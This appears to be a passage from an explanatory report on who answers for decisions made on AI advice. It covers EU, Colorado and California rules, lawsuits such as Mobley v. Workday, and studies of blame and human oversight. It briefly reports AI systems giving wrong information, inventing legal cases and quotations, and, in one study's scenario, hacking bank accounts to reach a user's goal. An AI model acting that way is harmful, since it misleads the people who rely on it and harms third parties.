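The EU's AI Act deals with advice more directly. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI, including employment and credit assessment according to National Law Review, and the Act normally classifies systems for these uses as high-risk. Under Article 26, in the European Commission's online edition, an employer that uses a high-risk system must tell people about it even if the system only assists in decisions about them. The employer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,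 training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months.

Under Article 14 in the Commission's edition, the vendor must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits and disregard or reverse its output. It must enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article mentions systems that give recommendations as a particular concern.

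A vendor can't escape these duties by having a manager approve each refusal. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems treat human involvement as a duty that follows from the high-risk classification, not a way to avoid it. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch reads the draft the same way.

Article 6, in the Commission's edition, makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they don't materially influence the outcome. Freshfields says human involvement may help a vendor argue that its system does only limited or preparatory work. But the exception doesn't apply to a listed system that profiles people, and scoring somebody's likely performance at work is profiling. The bookkeeper's score would therefore almost certainly be high-risk.

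None of this helps the bookkeeper yet, because in July 2026 the European Union moved the start of these duties for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Even then, the duties will not apply to a system already on the market unless its design changes significantly. Once one unit has been lawfully sold before the deadline, later units of the same type and model with an unchanged design are also exempt. A vendor that sells its scoring tool before the deadline and does not significantly change its design could therefore avoid the duties for years, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Disputes are likely over how much retraining counts as a significant change.

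Under Article 86 in the Commission's edition, the Act also entitles people to an explanation from an organisation that made a significant decision based on a high-risk system's output, which includes decisions by a manager who follows a score. According to the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this right starts on August 2, 2026. The July amendments to the timetable didn't postpone it, but they did postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so it is uncertain whether the bookkeeper could use the right before December 2027.

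### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains that the original covered AI that made an important decision or was a "substantial factor" in one. The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189 of the Colorado General Assembly, covers AI that "materially influences" decisions in areas such as employment, lending, housing and insurance. A score materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people or recommending one of them. The bookkeeper's score meets this test, even though a manager made the final choice.

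The employer must give notice that it uses such a tool. Within 30 days of refusing the bookkeeper, it must describe the part the tool played and explain how to get more information. The bookkeeper can correct wrong facts, though not the score, and can ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to change the decision. They must also consider the primary evidence and not simply default to the system's output.

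The law doesn't cover tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. An employer could have a language model summarise the bookkeeper's application without triggering these duties, but the duties would apply if the model added a recommendation that influenced the decision. The distinction may be hard to apply in practice, since a summary that leaves out the bookkeeper's best job can hurt the application as much as a low score.

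According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (May 2026), the new law applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. Colorado's attorney general can issue rules on what "materially influence" means, so the law's scope may still change.

California's test is much narrower. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the technology's output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision.

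In an earlier draft, from March 2024, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) proposed to also include scores that a human reviewer used "as a primary factor". That would have covered the bookkeeper's case however carefully the manager had read the file. Under the final text, coverage depends on what the manager did, and the tool in the example is covered because the manager looked only at the score.

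Even so, the bookkeeper may not be able to opt out of automated scoring. An employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out from automated scoring in hiring if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The employer still has to give notice before using the tool and, on request, explain the tool's logic and how it used the output. Businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply with this part of the regulations.

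Both states partly exempt insurers. California's privacy regulations don't cover personal data that falls under the state's insurance code, and Colorado treats insurers as already compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to its insurance rules on algorithms. An underwriter who follows an AI's price recommendation may therefore face different duties from a manager at the same company who follows an AI's assessment of a job applicant.

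### How much human review is enough

| Rule | When advice is covered | What a manager's review changes | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after the SCHUFA judgment | The person deciding draws strongly on the score | May take the score outside the rule, but the court set no threshold | Now |
| EU AI Act | The system is meant for a listed use, such as hiring | Nothing by itself, because oversight is one of the duties | From December 2, 2027 |
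| Colorado | The output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | Nothing, unless the output no longer affects the outcome | From January 1, 2027 |
| California | The business decides without human involvement | Takes the tool outside the rule if the reviewer meets the conditions | Compliance by January 1, 2027 |

It is fairly settled that an AI's score counts as a decision, not just advice, when a manager approves refusals by looking only at the score. It is harder to classify the score when the manager reads every file and nearly always agrees with the AI.

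Suppose managers read the files of 1,000 applicants with low scores and refuse 980 of them. The tool is probably outside California's rule, because the rule's conditions concern the reviewer's knowledge, analysis and authority and don't mention how often the reviewer disagrees with the score. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the score could well count as a decision, because a 98% refusal rate looks a lot like "almost all cases".

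The refusal rate is ambiguous evidence, though, because careful managers will often agree with an accurate score for good reasons. The employer can test this by having managers judge a random sample of low-scoring applicants without seeing the scores. If they refuse 95% of the sample, the score makes little difference. If they refuse 60%, the score seems to change the result for about 38% of these applicants, and the employer could hardly call its influence minor. None of these rules requires such a test, but its results would be better evidence than a signed form stating that somebody had reviewed each file. They would not prove that the reviews had caught the AI's mistakes.

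### The vendor as the employer's agent

Suppose the bookkeeper suspects age discrimination and sues in the US. The employer can't defend itself by blaming the software, since US anti-discrimination law covers the employer's selection methods as well as its managers' motives. The manager probably won't have to pay personally, because federal appeals courts have generally held that these laws make employers, not individual supervisors, liable. The vendor's liability is less settled.

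The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Workday replied that it was neither his prospective employer nor an employment agency.

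In July 2024 the judge allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Employers had allegedly delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting some applicants and moving others forward. The judge distinguished Workday's software from a spreadsheet or email program, which an employer may also use in hiring but which takes no part in choosing applicants. Recommending candidates counted as taking part, so a vendor can't rely on the fact that its customers make the final choice. The judge rejected the separate argument that Workday was an employment agency.

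In May 2025 the judge let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over so that they could join the age claim. The two rulings held that the claims were plausible enough to proceed and that the applicants had enough in common to be considered together at that stage. Neither found that Workday had discriminated.

Mobley's age claim relies on disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms older people disproportionately even if nobody intended it. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that this part of the age discrimination law protects employees but not outside applicants. This limit isn't specific to AI, but it means the bookkeeper could have a claim over the software's refusal in one part of the country and not in another.

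If vendors are liable as agents, their exposure is large because one model may screen people for hundreds of employers. As Hedden and Raghavan argue, discrimination by a single algorithm is also easier to find, which would help applicants' lawyers.

### Sharing the cost

Under Colorado's new law, a court hearing a discrimination case about a decision that AI materially influenced must divide fault between the vendor and the employer according to how much each contributed. For example, if the bookkeeper's loss is $40,000 and the court finds the employer 70% at fault and the vendor 30%, the employer's share is $28,000 and the vendor's is $12,000. The law leaves existing rules to determine whether the bookkeeper could collect the full $40,000 from one of them.

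The vendor is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the vendor intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If the manager had instead pasted the applications into a general-purpose chatbot and asked for a ranking, the employer might bear the whole cost. An employer that wants to share the risk therefore has a reason to buy a tool made for hiring and follow the vendor's instructions.

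The law also voids any contract clause that shifts liability for one party's own discrimination to the other. Either party can still buy insurance, and a vendor that met its disclosure duties keeps its protection when a customer misuses its tool.

These rules apply only to discrimination. If the employer merely fails to send the required notice, the bookkeeper can't sue under the new law, because only the attorney general can enforce that duty. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give the company 60 days to correct a violation that can be corrected.

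### Wrong advice from a chatbot

A company's responsibility is clearer when its AI gives wrong information directly to a customer. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, concerned a chatbot on the airline's website. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after his grandmother's death, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after the trip. The airline's policy, on another page of the site, didn't allow this.

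Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. Moffatt had no duty to check one part of the website against another, and the tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it applies the ordinary principle that a company is responsible for what it tells its customers. If the employer's chatbot had told the bookkeeper the wrong closing date, the employer could not have blamed the chatbot either. The bookkeeper would still have to prove a loss, which is harder for a missed chance at a job than for an overpriced ticket.

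### European liability for advice

In Europe, the bookkeeper could claim compensation for a breach of the GDPR, including for distress. But the Court of Justice has held that a breach without actual damage is not enough, and the bookkeeper would have to show that the breach caused the damage. If the manager would have refused anyway, lost wages would be hard to recover. EU law also prohibits age discrimination in hiring, whether or not the employer used software.

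The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove that someone's fault had led to harm from AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume a link between the fault and the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

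The withdrawn proposal would not have helped the bookkeeper much, though people sometimes describe its withdrawal as leaving a gap for victims of bad AI advice. Its preamble excluded cases in which AI only gave information or advice and a person then took it into account and acted. The reasoning was that the harm could be traced to the person's act in the usual way. That reasoning underestimates the problem, because the bookkeeper would still need to know how the vendor had calculated the score to show that anyone was at fault.

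The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if the technical evidence is excessively difficult to obtain or explain.

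The directive still won't help the bookkeeper, because it covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. Its preamble states that neither financial loss nor discrimination alone gives rise to liability. For the same reason, a company that loses money after following an AI sales forecast can't claim under the directive and has to rely on its contract with the vendor.

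The new product liability directive matters more when bad advice leads to physical harm, as when an AI adviser recommends the wrong dose and a doctor prescribes it. The law on such cases is unsettled. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product, and in 2021 the Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that harmful advice in a health column did not make the newspaper a defective product. A manufacturer could argue that a wrong recommendation is likewise only information.

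The better argument seems to be that the software is defective if it produces dangerous recommendations in the use it was made for. The software calculates a dose for a particular patient, and the hospital paid for that calculation, whereas a newspaper column is the same for every reader. The argument is weaker for a general-purpose language model that answers a medical question, because its answer looks more like the column. The courts will have to decide where to draw this line and how much responsibility lies with a doctor who should have noticed the mistake.

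### Directors who rely on AI

Suppose the employer's board had approved the scoring tool for the whole company, and shareholders sue the directors after an expensive discrimination case. Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where section 141(e) of the corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. It also protects reliance on "any other person" if the company chose that person with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the person's expertise.

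If the head of personnel presented test results for the tool, the directors relied on an officer. They should be protected even if the officer used AI to help write the report, provided they had no reason to doubt it. Their position is different if they asked a language model whether the tool was lawful and acted on its answer, because the statute refers to a person and a model is not one. The directors could argue that the company that provides the model is a legal person with relevant expertise, but it never gave an opinion on this tool and may well have warned users not to rely on the model's answers.

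Directors who lose this protection lose a convenient defence, but they are not automatically liable. Shareholders who accuse them of carelessness must still show gross negligence, and many Delaware companies have charters that exempt directors from paying damages for it.

The law doesn't protect directors who accept advice blindly, even from a human expert. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court refused protection to directors who approved the sale of their company after a 20-minute oral presentation, without asking how the price had been set. A board that adopts an AI's recommendation should therefore be able to show that it asked how the system had performed on similar questions and that somebody competent checked the answer. The simplest precaution is to have a named officer or outside expert examine the AI's work and present the conclusion as their own opinion.

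### Professionals who use AI

That expert then takes on the risk. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The judge accepted that lawyers may use AI, but held them responsible for making sure their filings are accurate. It is settled that a lawyer who signs a document is responsible for its contents, whatever tool produced them.

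Clients usually have to find the errors in consultants' reports themselves, because the reports aren't filed in court. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm delivered a report to a government department on the computer system that penalises people on welfare benefits, under a contract worth about A$440,000. An academic noticed that the report cited publications that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the firm's use of GPT-4o for part of the work, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

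The firm and its client agreed on the refund themselves, so it doesn't show what a court would have awarded. A client that wants more than a refund normally has to prove that the errors caused it a loss, which is difficult if the recommendations were sound. Suppose the bookkeeper's employer had paid a consultant to check the scoring tool for age bias, and the consultant had delivered a report with invented test results. The employer could try to recover what the discrimination case had cost it, up to any limit in the contract. The bookkeeper has no contract with the consultant and would probably have to pursue the employer or the vendor.

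## How blame and sign-off change the use of advice

Courts decide who pays for a bad decision only after the harm has happened, so the person who signs has to guess how much blame a mistake would bring, and that guess can change the decision. Someone who expects more blame for ignoring an AI than for following it will tend to follow it, even with good reason not to, while someone who thinks relying on AI looks weak will ignore some of its good advice.

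### The signer's choice

Suppose an AI recommends approving a business loan, and a loan officer has to sign the decision.

| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer follows it | The customer repays, but colleagues may wonder what the officer contributed | The bank loses money, and the officer can point to the recommendation |
| Officer overrides it | The bank loses a good customer, against a written recommendation | The bank avoids a loss, though nobody may ever find out |

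After visiting the firm, the officer thinks there is a 60% chance that the advice is wrong. If wrongly following the advice and wrongly overriding it would do the bank equal harm, the officer should override it, because that would be right in 60 out of 100 such cases, compared with 40 for following it.

But suppose a mistake made against the advice brings three times as much blame as one made by following it. If the officer is 60% sure the advice is wrong, overriding it carries an expected blame of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and following it carries 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The officer is safer following advice that is probably wrong. Overriding becomes safer only when the officer is more than 75% sure the advice is wrong, so the bank gets no benefit from weaker doubts.

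Blame also depends on whether anyone notices the mistake. A nervous loan officer may refuse too many applicants, because a default is visible but people usually can't see that a refused applicant would have repaid. An adviser's recommendation to approve could correct this by making a default less embarrassing for the officer. Protection from blame can therefore improve decisions if people were too cautious before.

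### Advice as cover

Judges who set bail face a similar imbalance. A judge looks mistaken if someone they release commits a crime or misses court, but nobody can see the mistake if they jail someone who would have done neither.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. A checklist gave each defendant a risk score from 0 to 24, and officials could tell the judge by telephone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk (a score below 14). The scoring method stayed the same, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction.

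After the law took effect, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get this lenient bail than those just above it. Before the law, the gap was 6.5 points, partly because judges already treated "moderate" risk more leniently than "high" risk. The gap grew by 6.2 points, which is about 40% of the 16% rate of lenient bail among defendants just above the cut-off. Albright estimates the effect of the recommendation at 30% to 40%, after allowing for the possibility that some judges did not use the risk levels until the law required it.

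Judges could depart from the recommendation by saying a few words on the telephone, such as "flight risk", so paperwork can't easily explain the change. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation lets a judge share the blame if a released defendant causes harm. In New York, judges have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, by contrast, a defendant released on low bail killed someone, and a prosecutor faced calls for removal partly because the bail had not matched the risk assessment.

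The study gives good evidence that recommendations change decisions, but weaker evidence that blame is the reason. Judges may instead have followed the new law because the legislature had told them what it wanted. Albright says more cautiously on the Minneapolis Fed's website that the results are consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions".

Protection from blame also doesn't seem to be enough to make judges follow every recommendation. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on risk tools in criminal courts and concluded that the tools have had modest effects at most and that judges often override them. Many of these overrides may be mistakes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Judges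 who follow such an algorithm to protect themselves may therefore still make better decisions.

Doctors who know how jurors assign blame may have a similar reason to accept even doubtful AI advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual treatment, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, say that lay jurors in US experiments are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting an AI's recommendation, although legal scholars had warned that following unusual advice would increase doctors' liability.

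But an adviser takes on only part of the responsibility. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants divided responsibility between a decision-maker and an adviser on a scale where 50 meant equal shares and higher numbers meant more for the adviser. When the decision-maker had followed advice to act generously, the average score was 35 for an AI adviser and 37.5 for a human one. These scores are for good behaviour, so they may not apply to blame for a bad loan.

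### When relying on AI looks weak

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) tested the opposite pressure on 450 American freelancers hired through the online marketplace Upwork. Each worker sorted 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories, such as dogs and bicycles. After choosing a category, the worker saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it if the two answers differed. The AI was right 85% of the time, and the instructions included this figure.

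The workers were competing for a second job at double the pay, and a personnel specialist's scores would help decide which 30% of them got it. For a third of the workers, the specialist saw only how many of their final answers were right. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist was supposed to favour whoever would be most accurate at the same task with the same kind of help.

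| | Reliance on AI hidden | Reliance on AI visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, out of all pictures | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Right before seeing the advice | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Right after seeing the advice | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Over 50 pictures, workers whose reliance was visible switched about two fewer times and got 1.35 fewer answers right. They took slightly longer over their first answers, but these were not significantly more accurate. They were also no better at rejecting bad advice. When Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the other group's switches in the data, that group's gain from the AI fell to almost exactly that of the workers whose reliance was visible.

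Both groups would have been right more often, about 85% of the time, if they had accepted every recommendation. The second group fell 8.6 points short of that, and visibility accounts for 2.7 of those points. Hiding employees' use of AI from their managers would therefore fix only part of the problem.

The workers seem to have worried about appearing unsure of themselves. After the task, they could choose one strength to include in their public feedback. Among those who expected the feedback also to show how much they had used the AI, 25.8% chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 11.9% of those whose reliance was hidden. Some workers had learned that the specialist already knew about their good records, but this made no difference.

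Their worry had some basis. Almog later had 93 of the workers score other people's results, and paid them more if the person they were matched with did well. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a score by about 1 point, while each extra point of reliance lowered it by 0.36. Three more switches therefore lowered a score slightly more than one wrong answer did. This penalty may be partly justified, because if two workers are equally accurate, the one who switched less probably gave better first answers. But the second job came with the same AI, so final accuracy should have mattered most.

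Workers in the experiment did a half-hour task and had never met their evaluator. Almog expects larger effects in ordinary jobs, where managers' criteria are vaguer. But the effect could be smaller among colleagues who have known one another for years, and the experiment's one sentence of reassurance is a poor test of that.

If a bank investigates every default but also praises independent thinking, one loan officer may follow the AI for fear of an inquiry while another in the same office overrides it for fear of looking dispensable. An applicant's result would then depend on what their officer fears, and a better AI would not remove that noise.

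### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where pilots mainly monitor the automation. They reacted wrongly, and the controls were designed so that neither could feel what the other was doing. American news reports concentrated more on the pilots' errors than on the fact that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this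 plane.

Operators aren't always blamed for accidents. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that these accidents became public only after months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. The operators also had no sign of the malfunction except patients' reports of pain.

These cases show how blame can fall on the wrong person, but a few famous accidents can't show how often it does. The pilots also made a mistake that they had time to correct. People sometimes blame the AI more than the person using it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. Blame averaged 78 for the AI and 45 for the user. But that user had only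 set a harmless goal. A loan officer who signs each approval looks much more like the person who made the decision, even if the bank allows three minutes for each file and the AI gives no reasons.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents and argued that human oversight often fails to provide the protection these policies promise. Governments adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one. Green cites evidence that training doesn't eliminate people's tendency to defer to automation, and that explanations can make them trust wrong advice more.

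Green also objects that oversight shifts blame from the leaders who chose a system to the employees who use it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology's vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief called the case "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", though he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green concludes that, because the chief and the vendors had decided to use the system, they were more responsible than the officers.

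Leaders can also use oversight to claim an algorithm's benefits while playing down its influence. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people criticised it. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. In the case before it, the court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that advice serves no purpose if it is never allowed to change a decision.

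Green's evidence on people's abilities is mixed in places. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and Green accepts that better designs may help. But the argument about blame doesn't depend on how well people perform, because even a perfect reviewer at the bank could not be responsible for an executive's decision to buy an unsuitable system.

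### What a person needs to answer for a decision

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reply to such criticism by setting out when oversight can work. They give four conditions, which apply to the loan officer as follows:

- Causal power: the officer can refuse the loan, and the refusal takes effect.
- Epistemic access: the officer knows enough about the applicant, the AI and its weaknesses to recognise a bad recommendation.
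- Self-control: the officer can choose freely and stay attentive, which rules out a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions: the officer wants to prevent bad loans.

Sterz and colleagues argue that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, and that someone who meets all four is also an effective overseer. Much of Green's criticism still holds on this view, because many people who sign decisions don't meet the conditions. An organisation can also check the conditions before it asks someone to sign off. Legal duties of oversight already include some of them, such as competence and authority. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) turns the conditions into advice for designers, such as making the role meaningful enough that people stay motivated, but this advice is untested.

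Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how having a real choice affects people's sense of responsibility. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible actions, and an AI could block some of the unsafe ones, leaving six, four, two or one. Participants could reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did.

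People who had only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than others did. They had also made more accurate decisions in the first nine emergencies, unsurprisingly, since the AI always left the correct action available. Among people with two, four or six actions, neither accuracy nor the sense of responsibility differed significantly. This doesn't show that two options are enough for a bank, because the experiment measured how responsible people felt, not whether others could fairly blame them. If the AI had left one good action and one obviously bad one, people would have had little real choice.

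The result is a problem for organisations that want both accuracy and a responsible human, because accuracy improved only when people had no real choice. One possible solution is to automate only the clear cases. In a version that Sterz and colleagues describe, the AI lists every answer it rates as plausible, and a person chooses only if there is more than one. The person then signs only the decisions that involved a choice. In some tasks, people who chose from such a list were more accurate.

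### Arrangements for sharing responsibility

| Arrangement | Purpose | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Record the person's view before showing the advice | Shows what the person contributed | Experiments suggest it can improve decisions |
| Show evaluators how often each person follows the AI | Exposes people who accept everything | Almog found that it reduces accuracy |
| Require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides | Discourages overrides based on hunches | In use, but Green says it needs evaluation |
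| Log overrides and their outcomes | Shows when overrides help | Proposed |
| Test the AI and its users together before adoption, then monitor them | Makes leaders justify the system | Proposed |
| Name an owner for the model | Gives someone responsibility for the advice itself | Proposed |

A record of first judgements protects an officer who had doubts about a loan, but it also lets the bank count how often the officer gave in to the AI. The workers in Almog's experiment faced this kind of record. The bank needs the data to learn whether overrides help, so it could have someone outside the officers' chain of command keep the log and report results by type of loan. Managers would then judge officers on how their decisions turned out, without seeing how often the officers had agreed with the AI. Almog recommends making individual choices less visible, but did not test this arrangement.

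Asking people for reasons only when they override the advice makes following it the easier choice. The bank may want this if most overrides are mistakes. If it also wants officers to point out what the AI has missed, it could ask for reasons in a random sample of the cases where they followed the advice.

If the bank investigates only overrides that went wrong, officers will learn that following the advice is safe for them. It could instead review followed and overridden advice at the same rate, including decisions that turned out well. Reviewers would ask whether the advice was reasonable given the file, and whether the officer knew something that wasn't in it. The bank can also include the AI in a noise audit by giving it the same cases as the staff.

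Green proposes that a government agency justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it. The agency would have to show by experiment, first with members of the public and then with its own staff, that people can oversee the system and that it improves their decisions. The public or an elected body would then have to approve it. A company could follow most of this process by having the executive who wants the system sign the justification and present the test results to the board.

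Someone also has to be accountable for the rule that turns a prediction into a recommendation. Kentucky's legislature recommended lenient bail for scores below 14, which covered 90% of cases, although judges had been granting it in only 32%. According to Albright, a cut-off of 4 would have matched the judges' existing practice. The same predictions could therefore have produced very different advice, and the judges deciding bail by telephone had not chosen the cut-off.

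A bank could name an owner for the model who answers for its cut-off, its data and its known weaknesses, while the loan officer answers for facts outside the file. The owner would have to explain a loan that failed because the model gave too little weight to debts listed in the application, and the officer would have to explain one that failed because the officer ignored a fire at the customer's factory. The owner would need the budget to test the model and the authority to switch it off. Otherwise the role would be another moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a system they have little control over.
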